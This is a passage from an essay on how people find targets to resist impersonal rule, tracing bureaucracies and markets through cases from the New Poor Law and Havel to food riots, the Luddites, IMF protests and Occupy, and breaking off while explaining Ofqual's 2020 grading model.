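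Older data protection law already gives people some help. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score, which makes it harder for the agency to shift responsibility to the lender. In 2025 the court held that a customer refused a mobile phone contract was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the company had used their data to assess them.

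Such an account could still leave people isolated. From it, the woman might learn that she was four points short on her score and $150 short on her income. That would help her with her next application, but it wouldn't tell her that the insurer's discount had shut out several hundred other people. To find that out, she would need figures on how many people each rule excludes, or an organisation that collects refusal letters and compares them.

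## How opponents of bureaucracies found someone to oppose

Offices refused people without explanation long before software did. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought such offices would make people violent. In *On violence*, Arendt (1969) added bureaucracy, as a modern form of government, to the ancient list that runs from monarchy to democracy. She called it "rule by Nobody" because an intricate system of bureaus governs and nobody is responsible. She reasoned that if a tyrant is a ruler who doesn't have to account for his actions, bureaucracy must be the worst tyranny, because people have nobody they could even ask for an account. Berkowitz (2022), in *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia*, notes that Arendt respected competent civil servants but worried about a society run by thousands of people doing their assigned duties, with none of them ultimately responsible for the result.

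Arendt expected violence to become more attractive as public life became more bureaucratic, because people would have nobody to complain to. She was writing during the student revolts of the late 1960s, which she thought were so chaotic partly because the students could not identify an enemy. She thought students in both Eastern Europe and the West were rebelling against ruling bureaucracies, including the big party machines. In her account, the Eastern students demanded free speech because they needed it before they could act at all, while many in the West dismissed it as irrelevant because they had it but found that it no longer got them anywhere.

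Arendt's own account of anger limits this prediction. She wrote that people don't fly into a rage at an earthquake, or at social conditions that seem unchangeable, but only when they suspect that conditions could be changed and nobody is changing them. So "a tyranny without a tyrant" should provoke violence only while people believe that somebody could run things differently, and resignation after that. Arendt didn't draw the conclusion about resignation. Kušar's *Razmerje oblasti in nasilja skozi prizmo vladavine Nikogar v delu O nasilju*, a Slovene essay on her book, comes closer to it by arguing that rule by Nobody lasts partly because it isolates people from one another.

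The student revolts are weak evidence for the prediction, because the students had more specific things to be angry about, such as the war in Vietnam. Arendt observed that when Senator Eugene McCarthy ran for president in 1968 as an opponent of the war, many young rebels eagerly took the chance to make the system work again. That fits her view that people turn to violence when they have no other way to act, but it also means that these rebels could recognise a target when somebody offered them one.

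The American civil rights movement is a better comparison. Arendt thought that its sit-ins and boycotts succeeded against discriminatory laws in the South but failed against living conditions in the big cities. A legislature could repeal a law, but no single body could end the poverty of a ghetto. But Arendt blamed the failure on a conflict of interests with poorer white residents over housing and schools, so the lack of a target was at most part of the problem.

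She also warned that rage becomes irrational when people direct it against substitutes, which are targets they can act against that represent a system of control but are not its source. Such targets look better in the history of earlier protests than in her account.

### Why impersonal rule lasts

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, had already explained why bureaucracies were spreading. In *Bureaucracy*, he likened them to machines and older kinds of administration to work done by hand. Trained officials with files and fixed rules are faster, more precise and often cheaper than local gentlemen who govern in their spare time, and they decide "without regard for persons".

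That phrase, though it sounds cold, contains Weber's case for the fairness of bureaucracy. Under a feudal lord, an outcome could depend on sympathy, gratitude or rank. A widow with no friends at court would do better with an official who didn't care who she was. Sparks and Jayaram make much the same case for replacing officials with software. Weber also described a route of appeal from a lower office to a higher one, which Arendt leaves out. But he didn't think equal treatment satisfied the poor, who want the authorities to make up for their disadvantages. A person refused under the same rule as everyone else may still have a grievance.

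Weber thought an established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy. The typical official is a small cog who can't start or stop the mechanism, and whose livelihood depends on it. The public can't do the officials' work, so there is chaos if the officials stop. Removing the person at the top may make no difference. When Otto von Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on without concern. Weber also thought the followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin were naive to want to destroy the public records, because officials and citizens would keep their habit of following the rules.

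Some officials are in a better position to disobey. Weber noted that those with property of their own can risk losing their posts, and that an elected official doesn't owe his position to his superiors.

We can compare these expectations with three earlier cases. People resisted in all three, so we can't use them to estimate how often others gave up.

| | Formally in charge | What people took as their target | How long it took | What changed |
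|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's New Poor Law | Parliament, through three commissioners | Workhouses, the commissioners and local boards | 13 years, from 1834 to 1847 | Ministers joined a new board, but the workhouses stayed |
| Communist Czechoslovakia | The Communist Party leadership | Rituals of loyalty, and later the party's leaders | Almost 13 years, from January 1977 to December 1989 | The party lost power |
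| Russian peasant revolts | The tsar | Landlords and officials | 88 years, from the revolt of 1773 to 1861 | A tsar abolished serfdom |

### Three commissioners and a missing clerk

In 1834 Parliament reformed poor relief in England and Wales. The new system was meant to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse, which split up families, if they wanted help. Parliament left the detailed rules to three commissioners in London, whom it barely supervised. Local ratepayers elected boards of guardians to carry out the commissioners' orders. An unemployed weaver who was refused bread could therefore blame the local officer, the guardians, the commissioners or the large majorities in Parliament that had voted for the Act.

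Opponents soon simplified this system. According to The Victorian Web, they called the workhouses "Bastilles", after the Paris prison, and the commissioners the "Three Bashaws of Somerset House", after high Ottoman officials and the commissioners' London offices. They also had places to gather. *The Battle of Bradford 1837* (Carter, 2006) describes a violent attack on the courthouse where Bradford's new guardians were meeting. *The Workhouse* (1992) finds that the favourite tactic in the towns was to assemble at the workhouse when work was scarce and demand relief without having to enter it. The workhouse was a substitute target, but a sensible one, because the frightened guardians had some power to meet the crowd's demands.

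Opponents in Huddersfield, a Yorkshire textile town, chose an even better target, the election of the clerk. A board of guardians could do no business without a clerk, so opponents tried to stop the board from electing one. According to the commissioners' own report, reproduced on the Victorian Web, the guardians voted 18 to 14 in February 1837 to adjourn without choosing a clerk, and 21 to 18 in April against electing one. In June a crowd forced open the workhouse gates, followed the guardians to a hotel and threw stones into their meeting room, and the guardians put off the election again.

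The commissioners' secretary, Edwin Chadwick, then wrote to the guardians that a majority could not lawfully block the election and that three willing members were enough to hold it. Twenty-five guardians came to the next meeting, and 16 of them opposed electing a clerk. The other nine were more than the law required, but they didn't elect one either. Joseph Armitage, a magistrate with a seat on the board, spent the meeting at the George Inn, having written that morning that he would probably be needed elsewhere to keep the peace.

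The commissioners blamed intimidation, and people did throw stones, but this explanation also suited the commissioners because it implied that respectable local people accepted the law. The Peel Web's *The state of the Huddersfield Union (April 1838)* says that many of the guardians were active in the movement against it. Across the north, according to The Victorian Web, many guardians and magistrates were determined to obstruct the Act, which made the assistant commissioners' work harder. Elected guardians were the kind of official Weber had in mind, and they could defy London without losing their livelihoods. At one point the government told the commissioners to withdraw their instructions to Huddersfield, and opponents kept the Act from working there for almost two years.

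The protesters' picture of the commissioners was only partly accurate. They suspected that the commissioners were setting up new local bodies to register births and deaths so that they could add poor relief later, and The Victorian Web finds some truth in this. But campaigners also publicised pamphlets that discussed killing infants to limit the population, and falsely claimed that the commissioners or their associates had written them. According to The Peel Web, the author was probably a crank. Campaigners reissued one of the pamphlets as *The Book of Murder*, which gave the public a memorable image of a dull administrative body.

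The scandal that brought down the commission also involved misplaced blame. In 1845 the public learned that hungry inmates of the Andover workhouse had been eating scraps from the old bones they were crushing for fertiliser. The local guardians had set rations below even the commissioners' meagre standard, and the workhouse master was taking some of the food or money for himself. But the commissioners had handled the affair badly, and a parliamentary inquiry condemned their methods. In 1847 Parliament replaced them with a board that included cabinet ministers, whom critics could question in Parliament. Workhouses continued, however, and most of those in the north were built over the next two decades. Relief outside workhouses also continued there, partly because it was cheaper and not only because of the protests.

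Some poor people appealed to one part of the bureaucracy against another. The National Archives' *Pauper Voices* draws on thousands of letters that people in poverty wrote to the central authority between 1834 and 1900. In these letters, according to The National Archives' *A ‘right’ to relief?*, paupers used the language of the law to hold local officials to account. The crowds had treated London as the enemy, but the letter writers hoped it would overrule local officials. The letters alone don't prove that it did, but their writers evidently thought they had someone to complain to.

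### The greengrocer's sign

The playwright Václav Havel described a system in which blame was harder to place. In *The Power of the Powerless*, an essay he wrote in communist Czechoslovakia in 1978, a greengrocer puts a sign in his window urging the workers of the world to unite. He doesn't care whether they do. Head office sent him the sign with the vegetables, and he displays it because everyone does and because refusing could cause trouble. Havel thought the sign's real meaning was that the greengrocer was obedient and wanted to be left in peace. The greengrocer would have been embarrassed to display a sign that said outright that he was afraid.

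Customers hardly notice the sign, but they have probably put up similar ones where they work. Together the signs remind everybody what is expected. Havel concluded that the line between rulers and ruled ran through each person, because everyone was both a victim and a supporter of the system. The prime minister was trapped in it too, but Havel held that people with more power bore more responsibility. This partly answers Arendt's worry that "where all are guilty, no one is", which she wrote about white liberals' confessions of collective guilt for racism.

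People who help uphold a system can resist it by stopping. Havel imagines that the greengrocer takes down the sign, stops voting in sham elections and starts speaking his mind at meetings. He loses his job as manager and is moved to the warehouse for less pay. He also loses his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him have nothing against him and are only doing what is expected of them. Havel thought they had to punish him because he had shown others that it was possible to refuse. The sign gave the greengrocer something to oppose without knowing who was in charge, and other people could see that it was gone.

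Refusal spread slowly, however. By January 1977 about 240 people, including Havel, had signed Charter 77, which asked the government to respect human rights agreements it had accepted. By 1989 fewer than 2,000 of the country's roughly 15 million people had signed. By then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send tanks, as it had in 1968, and neighbouring communist governments were falling. On 17 November 1989 the police beat student demonstrators in Prague. A false report that they had killed a student named Martin Šmíd helped bring larger crowds into the streets.

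Havel helped found Civic Forum, which spoke for the protesters. He had written that everyone sustained the system, but Civic Forum's first demands included the resignation of several named leaders. The party's general secretary resigned within a week. By the end of December the party had lost its monopoly on power and Havel was president. Shared complicity helps explain why people had obeyed for so long, but to end the system, protesters still needed particular people to give up their offices.

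### The good tsar

Rebels can also attack officials and spare the person with the most power. The English rebels who entered London in 1381 declared themselves loyal to King Richard II but beheaded his chancellor and his treasurer. Many of them also burned the manorial records that listed what serfs owed, but as Weber would have expected, this did not end the obligations. The king, who was 14, promised to free the serfs and revoked the promise within weeks.

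Russian peasants similarly believed in a good tsar whose landlords and officials kept his kindness from reaching them. In 1773 Yemelyan Pugachev, a Cossack, started a huge revolt by claiming to be Peter III, a tsar who had died after a coup eleven years earlier. His followers killed landlords and officials in the name of their rightful ruler. Catherine the Great's army defeated them, and serfdom continued for most of another century. Alexander II, who abolished serfdom in 1861, had warned the nobility that it was better to end it from above than to wait for the serfs to end it from below. Fear of revolt therefore had some influence on abolition, which came too late for Pugachev's followers.

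The abolition of serfdom led to another revolt. Peasants still owed labour or payments to their landlords, and many couldn't believe that the tsar had meant this. In the village of Bezdna, a peasant named Anton Petrov studied the long statute and announced that it granted full freedom at once. Thousands came to hear him, and many stopped working for their landlords. Soldiers fired into the crowd, killing dozens, and the authorities executed Petrov. His reading was wrong, since the tsar had approved these obligations.

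The historian Daniel Field, in *Rebels in the Name of the Tsar* (1976), doubts that such peasants were simply naive. A man who refused to work for his landlord could say, if soldiers came, that he had thought he was obeying the tsar. The belief could also give villagers a reason to act together without seeing themselves as rebels. And officials sometimes did fail to carry out a ruler's wishes. Weber mentions that Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, which his officials ignored as the passing ideas of an amateur.

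Still, the belief in a good tsar put the man who could change the law beyond criticism. In January 1905 workers in St Petersburg marched to the Winter Palace with a petition that asked Nicholas II to tear down the wall between himself and his people. He wasn't there, and his soldiers killed more than a hundred of the marchers, which badly damaged the belief. That October, after a general strike had stopped the railways, Nicholas promised an elected parliament. The workers now had the right target, but unlike the peasants who appealed to the tsar's kindness, they also had leverage, meaning that they could hurt the government by withdrawing something it needed.

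### Officials who can refuse

People in these cases found targets in systems that seemed to have none, or whose real head they did not want to blame. The targets included a workhouse, a shop sign and a landlord's records, which had little in common except that people could reach them. Even an inaccurate target could bring people together, as the false report from Prague did. But protesters who wanted a concession needed somebody who could grant it, as in Santiago, or somebody who could stop cooperating with those in charge.

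Arendt put great weight on this last possibility. She argued that even a tyrant needs helpers, and that a government's advantage in weapons lasts only as long as its soldiers are willing to use them. During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, she noted, the weapons changed hands within hours in some places. The Leipzig marchers of 1989 likewise depended on the security forces holding back. In Arendt's own time, when the National Guard confronted unarmed students at Berkeley, one guardsman threw down his weapon and shouted, "I can't stand this any more". The authorities sent him for a psychiatric examination, but they would have had a serious problem if his whole company had done the same.

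Arendt thought robot soldiers would free a ruler from depending on other people and might let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button. The comparison between bureaucracies and AI fails here, because a guardian in Huddersfield could be shamed by his neighbours, persuaded, or even recruited to the movement, and nobody can do any of that to a program that screens tenants. Kušar suggests that we may one day have to replace Arendt's phrase about the "anonymous power of the administrators" with one about the anonymous power of artificial intelligence.

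People still choose, buy and maintain AI systems, and a leasing agent or benefits clerk often still delivers the result. Some of them could refuse, though a clerk who cannot override a decision can do little by refusing. Officials also sometimes use their discretion badly. The officials who ignored Frederick's decrees kept people in serfdom, and the workhouse master at Andover left hungry people with even less to eat. Software that followed the rules exactly would have prevented both abuses, but it would also have enforced cruel rules.

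The three commissioners could do very little in Huddersfield until the guardians elected a clerk. If the commissioners could have used software to decide every claim and pay it directly from London, they would not have needed a clerk, and the crowd would have had no meeting to interrupt.

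## How opponents of market forces found someone to oppose

People who hated the New Poor Law knew that three commissioners in London had written its rules. Someone ruined by the price of bread or the interest on a loan may have no such officials to blame. The philosopher Byung-Chul Han thinks market societies now leave people with nobody to oppose. In *Why revolution is no longer possible*, an essay in Our World, he argues that factory owners once openly exploited workers, who therefore had a visible enemy. Now, he says, each worker is an entrepreneur who exploits himself, "master and slave in one", and people who fail feel ashamed and blame themselves instead of society.

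Han contrasts the present with the 1980s, when even German schoolchildren marched against a census that asked about little more than people's jobs, education and distance from work. People now reveal far more about themselves voluntarily, and he asks what they could protest against except themselves. Competition also divides colleagues. If Han is right, exposing a hidden culprit would achieve little, because people would be too isolated and exhausted to act.

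Han's main example is South Korea, which borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and had to adopt market reforms in return. He reports hardly any resistance there, but widespread depression and the world's highest suicide rate. *Was the economic crisis 1997–1998 responsible for rising suicide rates in East/Southeast Asia?* (Chang et al., 2009) found that the suicide rate among South Korean men rose by 45 per cent in a year during the crisis, though this doesn't show whether the men blamed themselves. Yet in the winter of 2016–17 millions of South Koreans demonstrated on successive Saturdays, until parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye and the constitutional court removed her. The protests showed that a tired, competitive society can still produce huge crowds. They are weaker evidence against Han's claim about opponents, because a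 corruption scandal had given the crowds a president to oppose.

Older cases can test whether people need a visible ruler before they resist a market. They can't test Han's idea that people now exploit themselves willingly, because hunger in the eighteenth century was not voluntary.

### This miller, this dealer

Bad harvests were often the main reason bread was expensive in eighteenth-century England. Farmers, dealers, carriers, millers and bakers all handled the grain, and any of them might be adding to the price. In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* (1971), the historian E. P. Thompson found that the poor were angry at particular people, "this miller, this dealer, those farmers hoarding grain".

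In 1766 crowds of weavers and labourers in Gloucestershire visited farms, mills and shops, sold the food at prices they thought fair, and generally gave the owners the money. Lacemakers in Honiton, Devon, returned the farmers' empty sacks too. The crowds were imitating emergency orders from before the Civil War, under which magistrates inspected barns and had grain sent to market at a reasonable price. People therefore knew what to do without a leader, and they often agreed on a price. In Norwich in 1740, a crowd pinned a note with its price for wheat to every baker's door.

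The targets were easy to reach. Few people lived far from a cornfield, mills stayed in one place, and market day brought the buyers together. Bakers were the closest, but crowds often went to the mill instead. Thompson thinks this was partly because magistrates publicly fixed how much a baker could earn on a loaf, so customers could see that he wasn't the one profiting.

Riots often brought relief. In Sherborne, Dorset, a crowd took flour from a mill in 1757, and someone left a letter threatening to pull down a farmer's barns. John Toogood, another farmer, helped raise about £100 to buy wheat at 10 or 12 shillings a bushel and sell it to the poor at 8 shillings until the harvest. He later advised his sons never to be the first to raise the price of corn. Thompson believes fear of riots held prices down even where nobody rioted, though he admits no price records can show what would have happened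 otherwise. Riots may have made shortages worse in the short term, since frightened farmers sometimes kept their grain from market for weeks.

A crowd could also win by attacking someone who had no choice. In the winter of 1800–01, a new law made millers produce only wholemeal flour, which many labourers thought too poor a food to work on. Women at Horsham in Sussex cut up a miller's sifting cloth because he had obeyed the law. He was a substitute target, but after actions like theirs, Parliament repealed the law in less than two months. By then ministers were losing patience with crowds that set prices. When people in Oxford sold some butter at a shilling a pound and gave the owner the money, the home secretary called it a violent attack on property.

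Adam Smith thought the crowds had picked the wrong people. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he compared the fear of grain dealers to the fear of witches. A dealer who holds back wheat in autumn to sell at a higher price in spring makes a poor harvest last longer, and so may prevent a famine. Thompson's evidence partly counters this. The poor worked in the granaries and drove the carts, and they often found stocks whose existence magistrates had denied in good faith, though finding a hoard doesn't prove that selling it at once was wise.

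Later historians have questioned other parts of Thompson's account. *Rural workers and the role of the rural in eighteenth-century English food rioting* disputes his view that farm labourers were relatively inactive. John Bohstedt puts more weight on necessity than on old ideas of a fair market. His paper *Food riots and the politics of provisions in world history* (2014) adds that rioters needed enough solidarity to act together and enough confidence that they would gain more than they risked, neither of which came from having a miller within walking distance.

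### Ned Ludd and Captain Swing

In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking stocking frames. War had damaged their trade, and some hosiers were cutting rates, hiring untrained workers and selling shoddy stockings cut from wide cloth. Most of the frames were an old design, and the knitters often spared those whose owners paid properly. They couldn't attack the war or the fashion for cheaper stockings, but they could punish an employer by destroying his equipment.

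The Luddites signed their letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a general who almost certainly never existed. An invented leader solves one of the problems Schelling saw in mobs, because the authorities can't find and remove him. Anyone could also act in Ludd's name, which made scattered attacks look like one campaign.

Some hosiers raised their rates for a time. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the trade, but the Lords rejected it, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The Machine Breakers*, noted that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808.

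Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had a different problem, because the machines they attacked could replace them. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) reports that the number of mechanical shears in the county rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then more than a third of the 3,378 croppers had no work.

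The farm labourers who rose in 1830 did better. They depended on hand threshing for winter work, which threshing machines were taking away. After the first attacks in Kent, farmers across southern and eastern England received threats signed "Swing". In *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm and Rudé (1969) counted 387 threshing machines destroyed. The courts tried 1,976 people, of whom 19 were hanged, 505 were sentenced to transportation, mostly to Australia, and 644 were sent to prison.

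When labourers asked a farmer for higher wages, he might answer that he couldn't afford them because of his rent and the tithes he owed the church. The tractor driver in *The Grapes of Wrath* makes a similar excuse, but here the next person to blame lived nearby. In several Sussex villages, labourers went to the parson and demanded that he reduce the tithes, sometimes with the farmers' encouragement.

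Wages rose in many places, and Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not soon return on the old scale. They considered this the most successful machine-breaking of the century. Many farmers had little to lose by giving up the machines, since hand labour was cheap in winter, and some left theirs out for the labourers to break. The machines the Luddites broke were just as easy to find, but their owners had much stronger reasons to replace them. A Yorkshire mill owner who gave up his shearing frames would have had to compete with rivals who kept theirs.

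### An agent and an auction

Bad harvests and falling prices left many Irish tenants unable to pay their rent in 1879 and 1880. No landlord controlled the weather or the cheap American food reaching British markets. Lord Erne owned land beside Lough Mask in County Mayo but lived elsewhere, while his agent, Captain Charles Boycott, lived there.

Lord Erne's tenants asked for a rent reduction of 25 per cent, and he offered 10. In September 1880 his land agent, Charles Boycott, tried to evict some of them. Charles Stewart Parnell, president of the Irish National Land League, had just urged people to shun anyone who took over an evicted tenant's farm, and Boycott's neighbours shunned him too. His labourers left, shopkeepers wouldn't serve him, and nobody would bring his post. Fifty volunteers from Ulster had to harvest his crops, with about a thousand soldiers and police to protect them. The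 operation cost around £10,000, for crops worth perhaps £500, and Boycott soon left for England.

The tenants had leverage over Boycott because he needed them every day, and it was hard to prosecute anyone for refusing to sell him bread. The Land Act of 1881 then let courts set fair rents, and they typically cut existing rents by about a fifth. Farm prices stayed low for much of the decade. Shunning an agent couldn't raise them, but the campaign moved part of the loss from the tenants to their landlords.

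In the early 1930s, American farmers' crop prices collapsed while their mortgage payments stayed the same. In August 1932 the Farmers' Holiday Association tried to raise prices by blocking roads in Iowa and keeping produce off the market. It had little success, because buyers could get food from farmers elsewhere.

Foreclosure sales were a better target because a lender had to announce the date, hold the sale in a known place and accept what the bidders offered. To win, farmers only had to control who bid. At these "penny auctions", neighbours came in large numbers, bid a few cents for a cow or a plough, and gave everything back to the indebted farmer. They also discouraged outsiders from bidding, sometimes by hanging a noose from the barn.

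In April 1933 a crowd of farmers in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged Judge Charles Bradley from his courtroom and put a rope around his neck because he wouldn't promise to stop approving foreclosures. He survived, and the governor sent in the National Guard. About 25 states passed laws that delayed or limited foreclosures, and in 1934 the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's by five votes to four. The economist Lee Alston later found that such laws discouraged private lending to other farmers.

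### Blaming the IMF

Many people and institutions contributed to the debt crisis of the 1980s. As Walton and Seddon (1994) explain in *Free Markets and Food Riots*, oil exporters put their new wealth into Western banks, which lent much of it to developing countries. Then oil prices rose again, export earnings fell, and tight monetary policies in the United States, Britain and West Germany pushed up interest rates. Developing countries owed $64 billion in 1970 and $686 billion in 1984. Someone in Cairo or Lima who could no longer afford bread might blame bankers, oil ministers, foreign central banks or the politicians at home who had borrowed the money.

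Opponents of market forces could direct their protests at a single institution, the IMF. It lent to governments in trouble on condition that they cut spending, which often meant cutting subsidies on food and fuel. Auvinen (1996), in *IMF intervention and political protest in the Third World*, points out that such cuts also make the government easy to blame, because people can see it raising the price. Protesters could therefore denounce the IMF and also put pressure on a minister who lived in the same city.

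In January 1977 Egypt's government, under pressure from the IMF, announced higher prices for bread and other basic goods. It cancelled the increases after two days of riots in which dozens of people died. Later governments raised the price of a loaf in steps and allowed loaves to shrink, so no single day was as provocative as the first announcement. More recent protests have also won concessions. *Structural adjustment, alienation, and mass protest* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Bujnoch, 2022) mentions Ecuador, where the government restored a fuel subsidy in 2019, and Jordan, where the prime minister resigned.

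Blaming the IMF suited local elites who had helped cause the trouble. The economist Meghnad Desai, reviewing Walton and Seddon's book for Times Higher Education, observed that these elites had pocketed the loans and could then blame international forces for the misery.

Having the IMF to blame may have led to more protest. *Global and National Sources of Political Protest* (John Walton and Charles Ragin, 1990) compared 56 debtor countries between 1976 and 1988. Protests were more likely and more severe where the IMF applied more pressure and where cities had grown faster than industry could employ their people. But Auvinen doubts the study's measure of IMF pressure, which relied on how often a country renegotiated its debts. A government might renegotiate because it had failed to make the cuts the IMF wanted, in which case its citizens had suffered less austerity.

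Reinsberg and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the IMF's involvement. Using data on up to 168 countries from 1980 to 2014, they controlled for the policies each loan required. Being in an IMF programme still raised the number of protests by at least 11 per cent, and by more under left-wing governments and in countries that had not borrowed recently. They attribute this to anger at leaders who seemed to have sold out to foreigners. That is plausible, but they inferred the anger from the increase their other variables didn't explain, and people may also protest against cuts they expect. Even if they are right, the size of the increase suggests that the IMF's involvement added to unrest that had other causes.

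### A street and a percentage

Occupy Wall Street began on 17 September 2011, a date proposed by the Canadian magazine *Adbusters*. The financial crisis of 2008 had involved lenders, rating agencies, regulators and home buyers, but the protesters summed it up with the name Wall Street and the slogan "We are the 99 per cent". Police had closed off Wall Street, so they camped in nearby Zuccotti Park, whose private owner had to keep it open day and night. Similar camps soon appeared in other cities. In London, a court order kept protesters away from the Stock Exchange, so they camped outside St Paul's Cathedral. The cathedral's dean resigned, although the protesters' intended target was the Stock Exchange.

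Almost anyone could count themselves among the slogan's 99 per cent, but it was much harder to say who in the other 1 per cent should do what. Many occupiers didn't want to make formal demands. New York's police cleared the park after two months. A Pew survey that winter found that 66 per cent of Americans saw strong conflicts between rich and poor, up from 47 per cent in 2009, though Occupy was only one possible reason for the rise. The economist Emmanuel Saez calculated that the top 1 per cent received 95 per cent of the growth in incomes between 2009 and 2012. That figure is somewhat inflated, because many rich people took income early to avoid a tax rise in 2013.

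A smaller campaign that autumn succeeded quickly. Bank of America planned to charge some customers $5 a month to use their debit cards. More than 300,000 people signed a petition against the fee, many threatened to move their money, and the bank dropped the plan in about a month. These customers were opposing one charge by one company and could withdraw their money from it, but they were also asking for far less than Occupy was.

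### What the targets had in common

| | Target | Why people could reach it | What they won | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English food riots, 1700s | Millers, dealers and farmers | Mills and markets were nearby | Cheaper grain and relief funds | Prices still rose after bad harvests |
| Luddites, from 1811 | Frames and shearing machines | They stood in local workshops and mills | Better rates for some knitters | Machines replaced most croppers |
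| Swing riots, 1830 | Threshing machines, farmers and parsons | All were in the village | Higher wages in many places | Threshing machines were slow to return |
| Captain Boycott, 1880 | A land agent | He needed his neighbours' labour | His departure, then courts to set rents | Farm prices stayed low |
| American farm auctions, early 1930s | The foreclosure sale | It had a fixed time and place | Farmers' property, then state laws | Some lenders became more cautious |
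| Austerity protests, 1970s and 1980s | The IMF and national governments | Ministers could cancel a price rise | Cancelled increases in some countries | The debts remained |
| Occupy, 2011 | Wall Street and the "1 per cent" | A park nearby had to stay open | More attention to inequality | Top incomes recovered first |

None of these protests reversed the market change that caused it. The successful ones mostly shifted more of the cost to others, such as a landlord, a lender or the richer residents of Sherborne, and this could decide whether a family kept its farm.

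The table also suggests that a target's size mattered less than how much it depended on the protesters. Boycott was a minor figure, but he couldn't live at Lough Mask without his neighbours. Wall Street was much closer to the source of the 2008 financial crisis, but it could keep operating while protesters camped in a park.

### Shame and scapegoats

Many people harmed by markets never choose a target. After the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed during the Depression, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how the villagers lived. Their *Marienthal* (1933) describes most families as resigned. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books and took less part in politics. They knew the factory had closed, so ignorance of the cause can't explain their passivity.

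The sociologist Ofer Sharone found more direct evidence of self-blame in *Flawed System/Flawed Self* (2013), which compares unemployed white-collar workers in the United States and Israel. The Americans had learned to treat a job search as a matter of presenting themselves well and getting on with the interviewer, and tended to conclude that something was wrong with them. The Israelis faced more tests and rigid requirements, and tended to blame the system. This casts some doubt on the idea that impersonal selection makes people blame themselves. It may even lead them to blame the system, provided they can see it happening. The woman with the gap in her work history is also selected impersonally, but she can't see the test.

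Other people do find someone to blame, but choose the wrong target. Danatbank, one of the German banks that failed in 1931, had a prominent Jewish chairman. Nazi propaganda used him to blame Jews for the crisis, giving voters a specific person to associate with an abstract disaster. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr et al., 2022) found that support for the Nazis rose more in towns exposed to failing banks, especially those with a history of antisemitism.

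During Indonesia's economic crisis, people turned against both their ruler and an ethnic minority. The currency had already collapsed when the government raised fuel prices under an IMF programme in May 1998. Students demanded that President Suharto resign, which he did within weeks. Meanwhile, rioters in Jakarta and other cities attacked ethnic Chinese shopkeepers and their families, and more than a thousand people died in the violence.

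One way to tell a substitute target from a scapegoat is to ask what the target could do to end the attack. A miller could sell his flour at the crowd's price and be left alone, but a Chinese family in Jakarta, attacked for its ethnicity, had no such option. The test doesn't settle every case, since some English crowds punished millers without demanding anything from them. But it does explain why Arendt's warning about rage against substitutes fits Jakarta much better than Sherborne.

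### The protests that didn't happen

People in these cases turned a failed harvest into a quarrel with a miller, and a world debt crisis into a quarrel with the IMF. They also invented two leaders. But historians chose these cases because people resisted, and a village that quietly accepted a threshing machine left much less to write about. The cases therefore don't prove that people will create a target whenever they lack one.

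Hardship often leads to no protest. Bohstedt's book *The Politics of Provisions* covers some 800 riots in England over three centuries, fewer than three a year on average, although they came in waves. He remarks in a later paper that if hunger and outrage were enough to cause riots, world history would consist mostly of food riots. Walton and Seddon list 146 austerity protests in 39 countries between 1976 and 1992, which Desai calculates as about one per country every four years. Auvinen cites earlier research in which nearly all prominent consumer riots followed subsidy cuts, but similar cuts in many countries provoked no conflict.

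These counts also have gaps. Desai complains that Walton and Seddon leave out India's many protests by the poor before it borrowed from the IMF. Journalists can also mislabel protests. *Food Riots in Bangladesh* examines unrest among garment workers in 2008, which the press reported as food riots. Rising food prices helped cause the unrest, but the protesters rarely targeted food markets or asked the authorities to act. Oxfam's *21st century food riots* warns that people in places without protests may still be resentful but have had no opportunity to protest.

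Ireland offers a qualitative comparison. About a million people died in the famine of 1845–49, while ships carried Irish food abroad. Crowds attacked some food carts and stores, and a few landlords were murdered, but no national movement emerged to force rents down. Thirty years later, a much less deadly crisis produced the Land League. By then more tenants could read a newspaper, many had savings or shop credit to lose, and the League had organisers and money from Irish emigrants in America. Land agents had also lived among their tenants during the famine, but starving people couldn't boycott them.

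## Government algorithms that became public grievances

In August 2020, the government abandoned a statistical model four days after English school-leavers received the grades it produced, even though the students had no rent or labour to withhold. People harmed by government software in three other cases, in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, waited between three and twenty years for their governments to back down.

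### How the model set a grade

Most university applicants in England take A levels, exams sat at 18, and many hold offers that depend on the results. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of COVID-19. Ministers wanted that year's grades to follow a similar pattern to those in earlier years, and left the exams regulator, Ofqual, to work out how to achieve this.

Ofqual asked teachers what grade each student would most likely have got and how the students ranked in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. Using them would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day.

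So for most classes Ofqual kept the rankings and ignored the grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method. For each subject at each school, the model began with the results of students there in recent years, usually three. It then adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The predicted share of students getting a given grade or higher was

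P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or higher. Based on earlier exam results, national patterns would predict a share of q for this year's students and p for the past ones. The proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual had is r, so the adjustment counts for less if many are missing.

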